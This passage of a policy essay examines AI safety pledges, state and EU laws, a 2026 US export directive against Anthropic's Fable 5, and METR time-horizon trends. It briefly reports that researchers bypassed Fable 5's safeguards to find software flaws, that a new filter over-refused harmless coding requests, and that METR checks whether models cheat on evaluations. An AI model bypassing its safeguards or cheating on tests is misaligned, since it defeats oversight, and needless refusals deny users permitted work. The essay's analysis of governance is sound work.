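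An analysis for the California Legislature confirms that the maximum fine of $1 million also applies to companies that break their own frameworks. That is small for the companies concerned. For one with $10 billion in annual revenue, it would be 0.01% of revenue. The fixed threshold for computing power could also become outdated, since developers can find ways to build better models without more computing power. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the threshold, but the legislature would still have to act on the advice.

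New York's law closely resembles California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

The EU comes closest to requiring a level of safety. The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce severe risks. Companies may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act's duties still apply to them. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, much as under the Seoul promise, but the European Commission can demand stronger safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

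Williams and Freund describe the company frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. In Europe, the frameworks can only have influenced the content of the rules, because the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before any company had published a framework.

### Did the pledges make the laws weaker?

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, also by Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million, but the version Hochul accepted has no such ban and much lower fines.

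Lawmakers also softened SB 53 before passing it. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. An earlier version had required companies to publish their assessments of internally used models, but lawmakers let them send these to the state in confidence instead.

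In both states, lawmakers required what the leading companies had already promised to do but failed to require more. The frameworks may have contributed to both results. A company that already publishes a framework loses little from a law requiring one, and may welcome the burden on its rivals. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The frameworks also gave governors a moderate alternative to a ban on dangerous releases.

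The evidence that pledges blocked the stricter bills is still circumstantial. Technology companies and investors lobbied against both bills, and they would have had the same commercial reasons to do so without the pledges. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it focused on the largest and most expensive models and did not account for whether a system was used in a risky setting.

In August 2025, OpenAI urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to let voluntary agreements stand in for state law by treating developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Lawmakers adopted a much narrower version in SB 53, which lets a company meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved, even if that standard is only guidance. But once a company chooses this option, failing to follow the guidance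 breaks California law, so a voluntary federal standard would become binding on that company.

### What became of federal law?

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 intended them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. About three months later, in October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that imposed binding testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. His administration had said in July that it was working on the order, so officials seem to have regarded the commitments as a stopgap.

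Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), federal policy in July 2026 still relied largely on voluntary testing, partnerships with companies and agencies' existing powers. Members of Congress had proposed making some pre-release tests mandatory.

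Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, so its inaction on AI is weak evidence that the pledges delayed binding rules. Some federal politicians tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

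### A voluntary system backed by export controls

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on the hacking abilities of AI models. It told agencies to develop secret tests that the National Security Agency would use to decide which models needed special attention. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

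An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May after technology executives objected and the president and his advisers had doubts. Just Security observed that industries often join voluntary schemes for self-interested reasons and argued that this one could give both the companies and the White House more power. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers refused to take part.

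Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued a directive that Anthropic could not refuse. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The directive, which arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

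The letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic considered the problem minor because every other model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

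The directive worked within hours because Congress had long before given the executive branch power over exports. The UN Security Council could act quickly against terrorist financing in 2001 because it, too, already had the power it needed. But a power written for one purpose can be poorly suited to another. The directive distinguished between users by nationality, although an American criminal could misuse the model just as easily as a foreign one.

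Other companies were soon affected. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers at the government's request, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. It received permission for a general release in July. When Fable 5 returned, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), although officials do not normally approve products under a purely voluntary scheme.

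In August, Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decided which standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, all without authority from Congress. He accepted that restricting Anthropic's models might have been legitimate, but feared that a president could use the same power to reward friends and punish critics.

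Conner also wrote that the administration was punishing companies for refusing its requests. The Fable 5 case only weakly supports that claim. Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test the model's safeguards, and agencies had not yet designed the voluntary framework. Its experience suggests that cooperating did not protect companies, which is more worrying for them than being punished for refusing.

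Companies threatened with export controls, like those threatened with regulation in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, volunteer to avoid something worse. But in that model, the public has to organise a campaign before a law can pass, which gives companies time to offer a compromise, whereas officials could impose export controls within hours. Companies may therefore promise more, but they are responding to what officials want, which may have little to do with how dangerous an AI model is.

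The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* was more hopeful about the June order. A compulsory system would need a government test that can tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the order told agencies to build one. On this view, the voluntary scheme could still lead to law. But the export controls did not follow that path. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting after release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

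The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it sets any level of safety. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the American companies that promised at Bletchley to let British officials test their models before release might be unable to keep that promise.

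Anthropic responded to the June directive by asking for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, with the same rules for every frontier developer. It also made new pledges, including earlier government access to its most advanced models and computing power for the government's tests. The company hoped these pledges, together with a shared industry standard for judging jailbreaks, would become the basis for regulation.

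## How fast must AI governance move?

Some parts of AI governance must move faster than others. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a rule that names particular tests can go out of date within a year, but a duty to report accidents can stay useful for decades. Governments can therefore take longer to set broad duties than to detect problems, act on them and update technical details.

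### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, the nonprofit that tracked the companies' safety frameworks, also measures how difficult a task AI models can complete. Its yardstick is how long the same task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. On that curve, the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person t hours is

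1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can still fail some two-hour tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

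Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

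The slowdown had not come by November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

### How much can change during a delay?

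If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) during a delay of T months. The table shows this growth for three delays from earlier sections, along with growth at the slower rate that METR found in 2025.

| Delay | Months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident to the adoption of two conventions | 5 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
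| Seoul announcement to the deadline for frameworks | 8.7 | 5.3 times | 2.4 times |
| Opening of the Council of Europe convention to its first ratification | 20.3 | 50 times | 7.5 times |

These figures are illustrative, because they apply the November 2026 rate to delays that began earlier. Actual growth during the convention's delay was probably less than 50-fold. A rise from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months after March 2025 implies a doubling about every 4.2 months, though METR changed its tasks during that period.

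Small errors in the rate also compound over long delays. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but even a 10% error would put growth over 20.3 months between 35-fold and 77-fold. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

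A model that can complete tasks 50 times as long is not 50 times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on what the tasks are, who can use the model and what safeguards it has. It may not be 50 times as capable either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of between two and 30 minutes in METR's data were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

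The trend may also be faster than progress in ordinary work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

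Despite those limits, the formula can help a regulator decide how often to review a technical rule. If the rule relies on a test that stops being useful once models can do tasks k times as long as when experts wrote it, the rule needs a review every 3.6 × log2(k) months. That is about seven months if k is four, and about a year if k is ten. California's yearly review of the computing threshold in SB 53 would therefore be frequent enough only if the threshold still made sense after a tenfold increase in the length of tasks models can do.

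### Adopting, detecting, enforcing and revising

Technical standards can be as slow as treaties, although complaints about slow governance are usually about how long governments take to adopt rules. ITU reports that ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, took four to five years to develop an AI risk management standard. Chris Meserole, who heads the industry's Frontier Model Forum, called that far too long. Over four years, the formula gives growth of more than 10,000 times, which is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

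Slow adoption does less harm when an official already has the power to act, as with the export controls on Claude Fable 5. Adopting a pledge quickly achieves little if nobody can enforce it. A watchdog graded the Seoul signatories nine days after their deadline and found frameworks missing, but Mistral still had not published one 16 months later.

Detecting a dangerous ability in a model takes longer than noticing that a document is missing. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to check whether the model cheated. METR also lacks the capacity to test every model. For part of 2026, it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

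Biological tests can take much longer. Anthropic reported when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 that stronger models were already available by the time laboratory trials ended. Suppose a trial takes six months, a regulator needs three more to decide what to do, and the company needs another three to comply. The horizon would grow about tenfold in that year.

A late result can still be useful if it shows danger. If a trial finds that last year's model helped novices make a pathogen, this year's stronger model can probably help them too, unless its safeguards are better. But if the trial finds the old model was harmless, that is weak evidence about its successor. Slow tests are therefore more useful for justifying a restriction than for showing that a new model is safe.

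Outsiders also need access to the evidence. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Other researchers could therefore read the conclusions quickly but not check them.

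Inspectors placed inside AI companies before a release could detect problems sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. He wants the law to require this of every frontier developer. He also wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. A rule that applies only at release would not cover the preceding months, when staff or a thief might already be using the model.

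Pledges have the clearest advantage over treaties when rules need revising. Anthropic changed its safety policy four times between April and July 2026, whereas an amendment to the Council of Europe convention needs every party's acceptance. But a company can also weaken its own rules within weeks. An independent body could update technical details nearly as fast, within limits set by law, without leaving the decision to the company.

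Even a small organisation struggles to keep its tests current. METR enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published results on longer tasks in November. Longer tasks are expensive because people have to attempt them first. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours. A regulator that relied on such tests would have to start paying for the next set before the current one stopped being useful.

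### Agreeing triggers in advance

If companies or governments agree beforehand on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous, they do not have to negotiate once it has, and only need to detect the danger and enforce the agreement. This is the reasoning behind if-then commitments such as Anthropic's original safety policy, and it could also apply to a treaty.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a conditional treaty. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would face audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

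Computing power can trigger a rule quickly because a developer can estimate before training how much it will use, and outsiders can measure it more easily than a dangerous ability. But like California's threshold, the trigger goes out of date as training methods improve. One treaty proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have governments meet at least once a year to update the threshold. Other researchers wanted revisions as often as every couple of months. At the November 2026 rate, the time horizon would grow tenfold between annual meetings but only about 1.5 times in two months.

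Researchers also disagree about how much computation should bring a model under an international agreement. The lowest thresholds in the proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and all are below the 10^26 in California's law. A low threshold would cover many harmless models, while a high one might miss efficient models that are dangerous.

A trigger based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but the evidence is often unclear. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion for tests that would leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Anthropic's experience suggests that such a trial would take too long if developers could release stronger models while it was running.

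The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that a model is safe. Delays in gathering evidence would then hold up the developer, who has the most reason to speed up the testing. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so a strict version of this rule would in practice ban new frontier models until the science improved.

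Governments drafting a treaty would also have to decide what should happen once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left the later levels mostly blank, because it was harder to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. Governments would face the same problem. They could leave the exact safeguards to an expert body and agree in the treaty only on who may order a pause.

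The strongest objection to negotiating all this early is that governments' priorities may change before they finish. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that governments will repeatedly discover that AI matters more than they had thought. Talks that began with deepfakes and copyright might turn to military power. Each change would bring in more senior politicians, who would have little reason to trust compromises their officials had made under earlier priorities.

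Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a minor subject. It nearly failed after AI became a major political issue, because governments reconsidered what their officials had agreed. He expects useful international agreements to come after a shock and to address one narrow problem. The 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme was narrow, although it did not last.

Leicht's argument is a stronger objection to a long negotiation over a comprehensive treaty than to preparing triggers. He wants experts to keep short proposals "in the drawer", like the off-the-shelf drafts that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. A draft could specify which event requires a warning or a pause, and leaders could decide in a crisis whether to sign it. That would save drafting time, but it would not bind anyone beforehand.

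Governments appear able to make narrow arrangements without waiting for a disaster. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline requires much less than a right to pause another country's training run, and each government would still decide what to report.

### Slowing the technology

If governments cannot act faster, companies could develop AI more slowly. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and returned to the subject on 30 November in an essay in which he also announced a training delay.

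Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

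The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated a much smaller effect on capabilities. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay, mainly because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

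Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period before companies could use a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effects of both waiting periods.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
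|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI takes over more research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3½ to 5 months |

The total delay can be longer than the waiting period because companies have to wait again with each new AI model. The figures are modelled medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer waiting period generously assumes that companies would apply it to every small improvement. The figures are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. On these estimates, repeated short waits slow AI more than one longer pause in pretraining.

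A delay can be useful even if it barely postpones new capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights better, the next model will be harder to steal. Six weeks is also long enough for one METR evaluation, and probably for several, but it is too short for most laboratory trials and far too short to pass a law.

The delay also applies to only one company. If competitors continue, it may change which company leads more than when dangerous models appear. Amodei answers that Anthropic's example helps persuade other companies to adopt safer practices, which he calls a race to the top. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate", so encouraging others to match it does little to make up for encouraging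 them to race.

Lifland objects that the slowdown would be much too short. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

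A long slowdown would therefore depend on the slowest kind of instrument. Oliver Guest estimated that a deep agreement between the United States and China would take about four years from a major shift in opinion. Congress could introduce a national waiting period more quickly because it wouldn't need China's consent, and an agency could then lengthen the period without a new law. But the longer the wait, the more American companies would risk losing their lead.

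### Letting institutions set the pace

Some researchers doubt that rules have to keep up with capabilities, because people and organisations take time to put a new technology to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities.

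One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years because of regulations and the need to protect patients. Regulators would then have years to prepare for new AI-designed drugs, even if the models that designed them improved tenfold in a single year.

On this argument, the Council of Europe convention's delay looks less serious than it does from the figure of 50 times. The convention mainly covers public authorities, and an agency has to buy a system, connect it to its records and train its staff before the system affects many people. The number of agencies using AI to make decisions about people would be a better measure of the harm from the delay than the length of the software tasks a model can complete.

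Kapoor and colleagues still see a need for governments to act. They want institutions to reform, for instance by finding ways to test drugs faster, and they want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital with secure software and tested backups is better protected against an AI-assisted attack, whichever model the attacker uses. Such measures can help even if nobody predicts which model will be dangerous and some developers break their promises.

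The argument is weaker for AI research itself, because an AI company can use a new model internally as soon as it is ready. METR's November assessment suggested that AI might be roughly doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a speed-up this large rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back AI research, though he accepts that a shortage could still slow it later.

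Kapoor and colleagues reply that quick gains on tasks with checkable answers do not show that AI can do open-ended research. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by frontier AI agents. The two positions are partly compatible, since AI could speed up coding and experiments inside a company long before it could choose good research questions or change how a hospital works.

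Misuse is harder for slow rules to handle. A criminal can use a model to find software flaws without the regulatory approval, procurement contracts or staff training that organisations often need before they can improve their defences. A hospital that takes years to adopt useful AI may take just as long to replace its insecure software, so its defences can fall behind the attacks.
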